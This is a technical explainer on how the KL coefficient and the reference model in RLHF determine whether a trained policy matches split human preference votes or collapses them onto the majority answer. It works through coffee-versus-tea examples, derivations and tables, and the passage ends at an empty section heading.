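# How the KL coefficient decides whether RLHF matches or collapses preference proportions

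## How RLHF turns split votes into a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and adjust the model to produce more of what people picked. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games. After OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 in 2022, it became a standard last stage in building a chat assistant.

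If 70 in 100 people prefer one answer and 30 prefer the other, the trained model could give the two answers in that ratio, give the majority answer nearly every time, or keep answering as it did before training. In theory, the outcome depends on the KL coefficient, which is a number in the training objective, and on the model from which training starts. The effect of both depends on the reward, so the first step is to work out what reward a split vote produces.

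The running example comes from *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024). The prompt is "Please suggest a drink", and one response suggests coffee while the other suggests tea. Suppose 70% of people prefer the coffee response.

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible complete response y by multiplying the probabilities of the response's successive tokens (words or pieces of words). This probability distribution is called the policy, π(y|x). A policy might suggest coffee 60% of the time and tea 40% of the time, so we can ask about proportions even for one model and one prompt.

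*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure that most later work follows. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The resulting model is the reference policy, π_ref, which later training is meant to stay close to. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the team split each ranking into pairwise labels that record which of two responses was preferred. The team used those labels to train a second network, the reward model, which assigns a single number, r(x, y), to any prompt x and response y. Finally, the team trained the policy to earn high rewards.

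### The reward as log-odds

To get from labels to numbers, the reward model needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden positive strength, and the chance that one response beats another is its share of their combined strength. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, writes the strength as e^r, which lets the reward r take any value, positive or negative:

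P(coffee preferred to tea) = e^r(coffee) / (e^r(coffee) + e^r(tea)) = σ(r(coffee) − r(tea))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u). The odds of coffee beating tea are then e raised to the reward difference, so the log-odds equal the reward difference. A 70 to 30 vote has odds of 7/3 and log-odds of ln(7/3), about 0.847.

Training does arrive at that number if nothing goes wrong. The reward model loses −ln(p) on each vote, where p is the probability it gave to the choice that the person made. Write d for the reward of coffee minus the reward of tea. Over many votes split 70 to 30, the average loss is

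L(d) = −0.7 ln σ(d) − 0.3 ln(1 − σ(d))

The derivative of the average loss is σ(d) − 0.7, which is zero only at d = 0.847. The loss is 0.693 at d = 0, where the reward model scores the drinks equally, and falls to 0.611 at d = 0.847. Raising the difference to 2 increases the loss to 0.727, because the model now gives coffee an 88% chance and incurs a large loss on each of the 30% of votes that go to tea.

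The remaining 0.611 is the entropy of the votes themselves, and no choice of rewards can remove it. Everything above that floor is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y))

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. For the 70 to 30 vote and an even prediction, it is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.082. This is the difference between the loss for the even prediction, 0.693, and the lowest possible loss, 0.611. Fitting the reward model therefore means reducing the KL divergence between people's vote shares and the shares the model predicts. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes it the same way. Xiao and colleagues prove more generally that the true rewards minimize the loss if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model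 and the loss is computed over the true distribution of comparisons.

The votes determine only the difference between two rewards, not a unique "true" value for each. Coffee at 0.847 and tea at 0 fit the votes as well as coffee at 5.847 and tea at 5. You can add any constant to both rewards, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift their rewards so that the contractors' own example responses scored zero on average. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, call the reward "scale-free" for this reason, but the term is loose because only the zero point is arbitrary. Doubling both rewards changes the implied vote from 70–30 to about 84–16.

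With two responses, some reward difference fits any split short of unanimity. With three, there may be no rewards that fit every split. Suppose coffee beats tea 70 to 30, tea beats juice 70 to 30, and juice beats coffee 70 to 30. No set of rewards can reproduce all three results. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the fitted rewards instead rank responses by their average win rate against the other candidates (the Borda score in voting theory), even with unlimited data and a separately adjustable reward for each response. Here the three averages are equal, so even before policy training begins, the reward model gives all three drinks the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair instead of 70 to 30.

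### How often labelers disagree

Ouyang and colleagues report that the labelers who produced their training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that a separate group that produced none of that data agreed 77.3% of the time. In a comparable paper from Anthropic, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers who did the labeling. That figure comes from about 320 examples, which the researchers suspected were a poor sample.

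Later papers misattribute these numbers. The 37% is the disagreement between researchers and crowdworkers in Bai's work, but Xiao and colleagues give it as the disagreement among Ouyang's annotators. They also give Ouyang's 23% as the disagreement between annotators and researchers in Bai's work. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports the corresponding 63% as agreement among Anthropic's annotators.

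A disagreement rate is also easy to mistake for a minority share. If a fraction p of people prefer coffee, two people drawn at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For a 70 to 30 split that is 58%, well below any of the rates above. Agreement of 72.6% would imply a split of about 84 to 16 if people divided in the same proportion on every pair of responses, but a real dataset surely mixes pairs on which nearly everyone agrees with pairs that split people almost evenly. The coffee and tea vote is therefore more contested than the average comparison in these datasets, though not unrealistic.

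Some disagreement between raters shrinks when they discuss the comparisons or get revised instructions, so it isn't a difference in taste. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% when they discussed them. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images, the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75% after the team rewrote the annotators' instructions. Elsewhere the raters' convictions seem to matter more. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of experts who rated AI responses in mental health, reports an intraclass correlation of 0.087 on a factor concerned with boundaries. This measure is roughly the share of variation in the scores that comes from the responses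 rather than the raters, so those scores depended mostly on who was rating.

A 70 to 30 split can come from a crowd of people with settled but different tastes, or from one person who picks coffee seven times in ten. The labels and the fitted reward look the same in both cases. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per annotator cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly divided between strong opposite preferences.

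A 70% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 0.847, but a reward model rarely has a hundred votes on one pair and must infer the 70% from votes on similar pairs. Bai and colleagues tested this inference by comparing reward differences with how often people preferred the higher-scoring response. The results lay very close to the logistic curve for a reward model trained only on helpfulness data. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident.

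The more damaging habit is to take a majority vote among several labelers and train only on the winner, which many developers do, according to Halpern and colleagues. If 70% of people prefer coffee and three labelers judge each pair, coffee wins the vote 78.4% of the time, so the reward difference rises from 0.847 to about 1.29. With a very large panel, coffee would always win, and the loss would push the reward difference up without limit.

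### What it means to match preferences

Xiao and colleagues call a policy preference matching when it gives responses in the proportions that the reward model implies. For two responses this just means that the policy's odds equal the preference odds: coffee 70% of the time, tea 30%. For more than two they use the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer lists. The probability of each response is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths, a formula also known as the softmax:

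π(y|x) = e^r(x,y) / Σ e^r(x,y′), where the sum runs over all possible responses y′

Give coffee, tea and juice strengths of 7, 3 and 2. A matching policy then suggests coffee 58.3% of the time, tea 25% and juice 16.7%. Coffee has lost its 70%, but the odds of coffee against tea are still 7 to 3, and they stay so however many drinks join the list. (The full Plackett–Luce model covers whole rankings, by repeating the same choice among whatever is left. Coffee first, tea second and juice last has probability 7/12 × 3/5, or 35%. Preference matching needs only the first choice.)

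Matching here means matching the reward model, which can differ from people's actual preferences. In the circle of three drinks above, a policy that suggests each drink a third of the time matches its reward model perfectly, even though people had a clear favorite in every pair.

Matching preference proportions makes sense only for some prompts. If 30% of labelers prefer a wrong answer to an arithmetic question, a model that matched them would give the wrong answer 30% of the time. Xiao and colleagues ask for matching only where no single answer is correct and the response depends on opinion or preference. They add that a reward model may generalize badly on some prompts, which would be another reason not to match its proportions there.

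### Why the reward alone is not enough

A policy trained only to maximize a reward that encodes a split vote does not reproduce the split. Xiao and colleagues show why with a vote of 51 to 49, where the reward difference between the two responses is ln(51/49), or about 0.04. If the less popular response has a reward of zero and the policy gives the more popular one with probability p, the average reward is 0.04 × p, which is highest when p is 1. A policy that matches the vote gets about 0.0204, while one that always gives the more popular response gets 0.04. The maximum is at p = 1 for any positive reward difference, so a vote of 99 to 1 leads to the same policy as a vote of 51 to 49.

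The proof assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that training finds the true maximum. The result is, as Xiao and colleagues say, "almost trivial", but it shows that proportions can survive only if the objective contains a term besides the reward. Raheja and Pochhi state the same result under the name preference collapse, which means that the policy puts nearly all its probability on one response even though people are split. In this case, the collapse happens because the objective has no penalty.

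RLHF as people practice it does have such a term. The policy is the one that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(·|x)‖π_ref(·|x))

where E is the average over responses drawn from the policy and β, the KL coefficient, is a positive number that the developers choose. (Some authors, Halpern and colleagues among them, write 1/β where this formula has β, so that a large β in their notation means a weak penalty.) Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit over-optimization, in which the policy drifts toward responses that the reward model overrates. They applied it token by token, and the sum over a response's tokens gives the log-ratio of the two policies for the whole response.

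The divergence is the same quantity as before, now measured between two policies. If the reference policy suggests coffee and tea equally often, a policy that suggests them 70 to 30 has a divergence of 0.082 from it, by the arithmetic above, and a policy that always suggests coffee has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.693. Moving from the 70 to 30 policy to always suggesting coffee raises the average reward by 0.3 × 0.847, about 0.254, and raises the penalty by 0.611 × β. Always suggesting coffee therefore scores higher than the 70 to 30 policy whenever β is below about 0.42. Developers can also choose other policies, and an exact formula gives the one that maximizes the objective.

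## The optimal policy and what the KL coefficient does to it

You can find the policy that maximizes the objective without calculus, by rewriting the objective until only one term depends on the policy. Fix a single prompt, so that x drops out of the notation. Start from the reference policy, multiply the probability of each response by e^(r(y)/β), and divide by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1 again. Call the result π*:

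π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y′) e^(r(y′)/β)

The multiplication favors responses with high rewards, and favors them more strongly when β is small. To see that π* is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

Now substitute this expression for the reward in the objective. The average reward and the KL penalty are both averages over responses drawn from the policy π, so they combine:

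E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

= β ln Z + β E[ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) − ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

= β ln Z − β E[ln(π(y)/π*(y))]

= β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Z depends on the reference policy, the rewards and β but not on π, so changing the policy can change only the last term. That term is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the only policy that reaches the objective's maximum, β ln Z. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) uses the same rewriting for the special case in which the reward is the model's own log-probability.

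The last line also shows that any other policy scores below the optimum by β times its KL divergence from π*, an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states directly. For example, suppose coffee and tea have rewards of 0.847 and 0, the reference policy suggests them equally often, and β = 1. Then Z = ½(7/3) + ½(1) = 5/3, and the highest possible score is ln(5/3), about 0.511. Suggesting coffee 70% of the time and tea 30% reaches that score, with an average reward of 0.593 minus a KL penalty of 0.082. Always suggesting coffee scores 0.154, and keeping the reference policy scores 0.424.

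The formula for π* is older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the same form through control theory in the 2000s to the language-model literature, which "largely rediscovered" it.

The derivation assumes, as Xiao and colleagues state, that the model can represent any distribution over responses and that training finds the global maximum. Neither assumption holds exactly. A language model uses one set of weights for every prompt, so changing its answers about drinks may change its answers about something else. And Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) remark in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that developers rarely train models to convergence, which leaves the policy closer to its starting point than the penalty alone would. So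 training moves the policy toward π*, but a real model may stop well before reaching it. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, so does π*, however high the reward, and better training on this objective cannot change that.

### The odds formula

To compare two responses, divide one probability by the other. Z is the same for both and cancels:

π*(coffee)/π*(tea) = π_ref(coffee)/π_ref(tea) × e^((r(coffee) − r(tea))/β)

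Under the Bradley–Terry model, e raised to the reward difference is the preference odds. Dividing the reward difference by β therefore raises the preference odds to the power 1/β:

policy odds = reference odds × (preference odds)^(1/β)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove the same result in Proposition 3.1 of *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. If a share p of raters prefers response y to response y′, the optimal policy gives y and y′ probabilities in the ratio π_ref(y) × p^(1/β) to π_ref(y′) × (1 − p)^(1/β). The proposition also shows that the optimum is the same for direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

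Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

policy log-odds = reference log-odds + (preference log-odds)/β

The reference policy contributes a fixed amount, and β scales only the contribution of the votes. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the optimal policy, but doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

Suppose the reference policy suggests coffee and tea equally often, so the reference odds are 1. (If the reference favored one drink, the policy odds below would all be multiplied by the reference odds.) At β = 1 the policy odds equal the preference odds, so the policy suggests coffee 70% of the time and tea 30%. They are equal because fitting the reward model took the logarithm of the preference odds, and the optimal policy reverses this by taking the exponential of the reward.

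The match holds for any number of responses. With a uniform reference and β = 1, π* is the softmax of the rewards, as preference matching requires.

A penalty for leaving the reference policy can produce the right preference proportions even when the reference is uniform and contains no information about those preferences. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the negative KL divergence into the policy's entropy, which is largest when the policy spreads its probability evenly, and an average of the reference policy's log-probabilities. If the reference gives n responses equal probability, that average is always −ln n, so the penalty depends only on how evenly the policy spreads its answers. At β = 1, the pull toward an even spread balances the pull toward the highest reward at the point where the proportions match. Xiao and colleagues prove that matching requires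 an entropy term in general, and the ordinary KL penalty reduces to entropy plus a constant only when the reference is uniform.

### How strongly each coefficient sharpens a vote

At β = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, and the odds become about 4,784 to 1. The table gives the majority answer's share in the optimal policy, with the reference still uniform. The last row gives the population support at which this share reaches 99%.

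| Support for the majority answer | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50.5% | 51% | 52.0% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 55.1% | 60% | 69.2% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 70% | 60.4% | 70% | 84.5% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 66.7% | 80% | 94.1% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 90% | 75.0% | 90% | 98.8% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Support needed for a 99% share | 99.99% | 99% | 90.9% | 61.3% | 51.1% |

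Whether a given β causes preference collapse depends on how evenly the vote is split. At β = 0.1, a 70 to 30 split collapses almost completely, while a 51 to 49 split becomes only about 60 to 40. For votes close to even, the policy multiplies the majority's distance from 50% by roughly 1/β, so one point above half becomes nearly ten points at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, this approximation fails because it would put the majority a hundred points above half, and the actual share levels off near 100%.

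For a given level of support, the majority's share reaches 99% when β equals the preference log-odds divided by ln 99 (about 4.595). This β is about 0.18 for 70% support and below 0.009 for 51% support.

The comparison in the previous section is a little artificial because it considers only two policies. Always suggesting coffee beats the 70 to 30 policy when β is below about 0.42, but at that value the optimal policy suggests coffee about 88% of the time. The optimal share changes smoothly with β, so there is no threshold at which the policy jumps to always suggesting the majority choice.

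Slocum and colleagues illustrate their proposition with a population whose preferences split 80 to 20 between two answers. At β = 0.1, which they place at the upper end of the range developers typically use, the preference odds of 4 become 4^10, or 1,048,576. The optimal policy therefore gives the majority's answer with 99.9999% probability and the minority's with 0.0001%.

### Very small and very large coefficients

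As β approaches zero, the exponent 1/β grows without limit, and any odds above 1 grow with it. In the limit, all the probability goes to the highest-reward response that the reference policy can produce. This agrees with the earlier result that maximizing the reward alone always gives the majority answer.

At any positive β, every response with nonzero probability under the reference policy keeps a nonzero probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves this and concludes that a policy with a KL penalty "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". That is correct about which responses have nonzero probability, but preference collapse, as defined here, is about proportions and can happen without any probability reaching zero. For example, a response with a probability of one in a million is still possible, but in practice users would never see it.

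Researchers also disagree about what causes the collapse. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximizing average reward, and treats the KL penalty as something that opposes collapse but needs careful tuning. With a uniform reference, the odds formula supports the second explanation, because raising β always moves the policy toward an even split and removing the penalty makes the collapse complete. But Slocum and colleagues have a point, because the same coefficient controls both how varied the policy's answers are and how closely it follows the reference. A developer who wants more variety therefore also has to accept more of the reference model's behavior.

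A large β causes the opposite error, overrepresenting the minority. The exponent falls below 1, which pulls the response proportions toward an even split. At β = 2 a 70% majority gets only 60.4% of the responses, and at β = 10 even a 99% majority gets only 61.3%. As β approaches infinity, the policy returns to the reference, which here means choosing a drink by coin toss no matter how people voted. Under a uniform reference, β = 1 is the only value that reproduces uneven splits.

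An even split, by contrast, stays even at every positive β. If two responses have the same reward, the preference odds are 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1, so the policy keeps the reference's ratio between them. In the circle of three drinks, the fitted rewards are all equal, so a uniform reference stays uniform however small β becomes. When β is exactly zero, the objective no longer determines the split, because every way of dividing the probability between the tied responses earns the same reward.

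Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested how ties behave in a toy problem with 100 possible actions. Actions in the first and third quarters earned equal rewards, and the rest earned none. When they trained a policy with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, it kept both rewarded regions at every positive β. They also trained a policy by self-distillation, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer. That policy settled on whichever region the starting policy slightly favored. They add that reinforcement learning does narrow a policy's answers in practice, but they attribute this to the optimization process because the optimum itself preserves ties.

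When β is small, however, even a slight preference can make the optimal policy choose one response nearly all of the time. Slocum and colleagues argue that this would happen with two synonyms between which people have no strong preference. Their claim is wrong if the split is exactly even. If the split is 52 to 48, the claim depends on β. The more popular word gets 69% of the uses at β = 0.1 and 99.97% at β = 0.01.

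A small β can also magnify errors in the estimated reward. Suppose people are evenly divided between two words, and the reward model learns this from 1,000 votes on the pair. The observed share will typically miss 50% by about 1.6 points, which puts the fitted log-odds off by about 0.063. At β = 0.1, that error turns an even split into 65 to 35. At β = 0.01, it gives a randomly determined word 99.8% of the uses. A policy trained with a very small β can therefore show a strong preference that nobody holds. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that a weak penalty can magnify errors that look minor in the reward model.

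### More than two answers

The odds formula applies to every pair of responses, so it also covers cases with more than two responses. With a uniform reference, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its softmax share raised to the power 1/β.

Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality. In it, 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% choose education and job training, 15% a universal basic income, and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy to stimulate job creation. Treat these as softmax shares, which means assuming that the minimum wage would beat job training 55 to 20 if people compared only those two. (A survey in which people pick one favorite doesn't establish that, because the supporters of the other two answers might mostly favor job training.)

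At β = 1 the policy reproduces the survey's proportions. At β = 0.5 the shares become about 81%, 11%, 6% and 3%. The minimum wage passes 99% when β falls to about 0.21, and at β = 0.1 it has over 99.99%. Job training, which one person in five chose, then comes up about once in 25,000 responses. At β = 2 the shares flatten to about 39%, 24%, 20% and 17%, so the least popular answer gets considerably more than its share in the survey.

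The distortion also changes the ratios among the losing answers. Job training has twice the support of tax cuts in the survey, but the policy gives it as an answer four times as often as tax cuts at β = 0.5 and 1,024 times as often at β = 0.1.

With more than two answers, the winner doesn't need a majority. If four answers have 30%, 25%, 25% and 20% of the support, the leading one gets about 75% of the responses at β = 0.1 and nearly all of them at β = 0.01, even though 70% of people would not have chosen it.

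### Whether sharpening is a defect

A developer might sometimes want the policy to depart from the labelers' proportions. On the arithmetic question that 30% of labelers get wrong, a matching policy would repeat their mistake 30% of the time, while the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would be wrong about once in 4,785 attempts.

A small β works much like a majority vote here. If five labelers judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 83.7% of the time. The optimal policy at β = 0.5 is right 84.5% of the time, so it removes roughly as much noise as a vote among five labelers. At β = 0.1, it removes as much as a vote among around 70.

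Slocum and colleagues present the loss of diversity as a problem, but they concede that overweighting the majority can be beneficial when preferences vary because of error. They trained on the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic, and they cite work that attributes much of the disagreement in that data to random noise. They offer this noise as one possible reason why the quality of their models fell as they pushed the models toward full proportionality.

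A small β removes labeling noise only if most labelers are right, because it amplifies the majority's preference whether or not that preference is correct. If 60% of labelers prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, the policy gives the wrong answer 98.3% of the time at β = 0.1, compared with 60% at β = 1. Developers who collapse several votes into one majority label before fitting the reward sharpen the preferences twice, first through the vote and then through a β below 1. With three labelers per pair, coffee's share at β = 0.5 rises from 84.5% to 93%.

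Even a question with one correct answer can have several good ways to reach it. Slocum and colleagues describe a hard geometry problem where 60% of the preferred solutions use synthetic methods, which reason directly from the figure, and 40% use coordinates. If only coordinates work, a policy that matched the preferences would need an average of 2.5 attempts to try them. At β = 0.1 it would need about 59, if each method counts as a single response. Someone who samples many solutions and checks them therefore has good reason to want the policy to keep using the less popular method.

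The case against sharpening is strongest when people really disagree. On the question about income inequality, the 45% who did not choose the minimum wage haven't made a labeling error, and a model that gives their views once in tens of thousands of responses presents a contested question as a settled one. According to Halpern and colleagues, the standard method treats conflicting preferences as noisy observations of a common truth, when they may be evidence of different values.

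The odds formula doesn't distinguish between these cases. An arithmetic question and a request for a drink that each get a 70 to 30 vote produce the same reward difference, and the same β applies to both. Lowering β to correct mistakes on the arithmetic question also makes tea almost disappear from the responses to the drink request. I don't think any single value of β can be right for a training set that mixes the two kinds of prompt, unless something else in the pipeline tells them apart.

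### Judging the result by average welfare

Matching also doesn't necessarily serve users better, even when they really disagree. A person who asks for a drink usually gets one suggestion. Suppose each user is satisfied only by the drink he or she prefers. Always suggesting coffee satisfies 70% of users, while the matching policy satisfies 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. The optimal policy at β = 0.5 satisfies about 64%, so sharpening is an improvement by this measure.

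Average utility doesn't show which users benefit. Under the matching policy a tea drinker gets tea 30% of the time, and at β = 0.1 almost never. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) give the example of two equally common types of user who prefer different responses, with a utility of 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the other. Any policy that gives both types the same mixture of responses has an average utility of 1/2, whatever the proportions. A policy that gives each type its preferred response has an average of 1, but it needs to take the user's type as an input.

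Votes also don't measure how much people care. Suppose the 70% who prefer coffee gain 0.1 utility from getting it, while the 30% who prefer tea gain 0.9 from getting tea. Always suggesting coffee yields an average utility of 0.07, and always suggesting tea yields 0.27. Economists who study voting measure this loss by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method delivers, in the worst case over possible populations. A distortion of 1 means the method loses no utility.

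Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, applied the measure to RLHF. In their model, each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses by an individual Bradley–Terry rule. A parameter η sets how reliably people choose the response that is better for them. (They call it β, but it is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) They limit the policy's KL divergence from the reference instead of penalizing it, and prove that the two approaches are equivalent, in that the policy that is optimal for a given KL coefficient also has the highest reward among all policies whose KL divergence from the reference is no larger.

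If there are many possible responses and each person contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (η/2)(1 + e^−η)/(1 − e^−η), which is about 2.5 at η = 5. As the KL limit relaxes, RLHF puts all its probability on the response with the highest average win rate, and its distortion is at most the square of that expression, about 6.4 at η = 5.

With the KL limit, RLHF can do much worse, and its distortion can grow exponentially with η. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses, a, b and c. Most people like c best, get a little from a and get nothing from b, while a tiny minority likes only b. Nearly all the comparisons involve c, which usually wins, but the minority's votes let b beat c slightly more often than a does. The reward model therefore scores b above a. If the reference policy almost never produces c, the KL limit leaves RLHF to choose between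 a and b, and it picks b, which is useless to nearly everyone.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) argues that this failure comes from the mismatch between the responses people compared and the responses the reference policy produces. The paper analyzes RLHF with rewards clipped to set limits. Over a representative range of KL strengths, it finds that distortion grows in proportion to η × B, up to logarithmic factors, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. When the distributions are the same, distortion grows only in proportion to η, which is the best possible rate up to a constant. The paper's lay summary describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

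The condition is plausible for the procedure that Xiao and colleagues describe, in which the reference policy generates the pairs that labelers compare. It is less plausible when developers reuse someone else's data, as Slocum and colleagues did when they fine-tuned a Mistral model on Anthropic's comparisons.

This is a real defense of RLHF, but it doesn't address the complaint about proportions. A policy can maximize average utility while giving the same answer every time, for example by always suggesting coffee when everyone cares equally about drinks. Minority answers can therefore disappear even when distortion is low, and a policy that matches the vote can still serve users poorly.

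If the aim is to serve each group, changing the mixture may be the wrong remedy. Using people's ratings of four coffees, Brodkey and colleagues tested a policy that can respond differently to different groups. Its average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, a method that optimizes directly against pairwise preferences and gives everyone the same mixture. Such a policy needs to know which group a user belongs to, which can't be learned from a 70 to 30 vote.

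## How a skewed reference model shifts the result

The examples so far used a reference policy that suggests coffee and tea equally often. Real reference policies pick up habits from their training text, and one might suggest tea nine times in ten before anyone votes. The log-odds formula from the previous section shows what happens to such a habit:

policy log-odds = reference log-odds + (preference log-odds)/β

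Raising β brings the policy closer to the reference only because it shrinks the vote.

Suppose the reference model suggests coffee 10% of the time, while 70% of people prefer it. The reference log-odds are ln(1/9), or −2.197, and the preference log-odds are 0.847. At β = 1 they sum to −1.350, so the optimal policy suggests coffee 20.6% of the time. With an even reference, the same β reproduced the vote exactly. Halving β doubles the preference term and raises coffee's share to 37.7%. At β = 0.1 the preference term is 8.47, which far outweighs the reference term and raises coffee's share to 99.8%.

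The table gives coffee's share in the optimal policy for the same 70 to 30 vote and four different references.

| Coffee's share in the reference | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 5.2% | 98.0% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 20.6% | 37.7% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 60.4% | 70% | 84.5% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 93.2% | 95.5% | 98.0% | over 99.99% |

In the last row, the reference and the vote both favor coffee, and their log-odds add up. At β = 1 coffee gets 95.5% of the responses, more than its share in either the reference or the vote. Tea gets 4.5%, although 30% of people prefer it.

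Changing the reference model shifts the log-odds by the same amount at every β, but the change in percentage points depends on β. Replacing the even reference with one that gives coffee 10% lowers coffee's share by 49 percentage points at β = 1 and by less than 0.2 points at β = 0.1.

With the 10% reference, coffee overtakes tea only when 0.847/β exceeds 2.197, so β must be below about 0.39. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) derives the odds formula and applies the same test to real data, counting the pairs in which the optimal policy would give the preferred response the higher probability. On the AlpacaFarm dataset, the share of such pairs ranged from 67% to 100% for Google's Gemma 7B IT and from 91% to 100% for Llama 2 7B Chat, depending on β. At some values of β, the reference would keep the less popular response ahead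 in up to a third of the pairs even if training were perfect.

### Coefficients that still give a match

A skewed reference doesn't rule out preference matching. Set the policy log-odds equal to the preference log-odds, and the formula gives the reference that a match requires:

reference odds = (preference odds)^(1 − 1/β)

Solving for the coefficient instead gives

β = preference log-odds / (preference log-odds − reference log-odds)

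An even reference has log-odds of zero, so the matching coefficient is β = 1, as before. If the reference suggests coffee 30% of the time, its log-odds are −0.847, and the matching coefficient is 0.847/1.695, or 0.5. This smaller β amplifies the preference just enough to offset the reference's skew against coffee. The reference odds of 3/7 multiplied by the squared preference odds of 49/9 give 7/3, which are the original preference odds.

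The next table gives the matching coefficient for several references and votes.

| Majority answer's share in the reference | 60% vote | 70% vote | 90% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | none | 1.92 | 1.23 |
| 80% | none | none | 2.71 |

Unless the reference model splits evenly between the two answers, the β that reproduces the vote depends on the vote itself, so no single β works for all prompts. For example, if the reference model gives the majority answer 10% of the time, a β of 0.28 matches a 70% vote. With the same reference and β, the majority answer gets only 32% of responses when the vote is 60%, and 99.7% when the vote is 90%.

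Where the table has "none", the reference already favors the majority answer at least as much as people do, and the vote can only push the policy further toward that answer. If the reference gives coffee 80% and 70% of people vote for it, coffee's share stays above 80% at every positive β and approaches 80% as β grows.

Even a reference model that matches people's preferences exactly can skew the result. If it suggests coffee 70% of the time and 70% of people prefer coffee, the optimal policy at β = 1 suggests coffee 84.5% of the time. Training moves the policy away from the correct 70% because it adds the preference in the votes to the same preference already in the reference.

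For a single β below 1 to match the preference proportions on every prompt, the reference model would have to favor the minority's choice each time, and favor it more strongly where the majority is larger. At β = 0.1, if 70% of people prefer a drink, the reference model would have to suggest it only about once in 2,050 responses. There is no reason to expect a pretrained model to be skewed so systematically.

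With more than two answers, one coefficient may not be enough to match the preference proportions, even for a single prompt. Suppose the drinks have strengths of 7 for coffee, 3 for tea and 2 for juice, and the reference suggests them in the ratio 3 to 7 to 7. At β = 0.5, the policy suggests coffee and tea in the right ratio, 7 to 3, but it suggests juice 11.8% of the time instead of 16.7%. Changing β to correct juice's share would make the ratio of coffee to tea wrong.

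Changing the type of penalty doesn't remove the problem. Xiao and colleagues show that for f-divergences, a family of measures that includes the KL divergence, the optimal policy is still the reference probability multiplied by some function of the reward. For divergences other than KL, that function isn't an exponential, so the policy can fail to match the preference proportions even when the reference is uniform and β = 1.

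### Two outcomes called preference collapse

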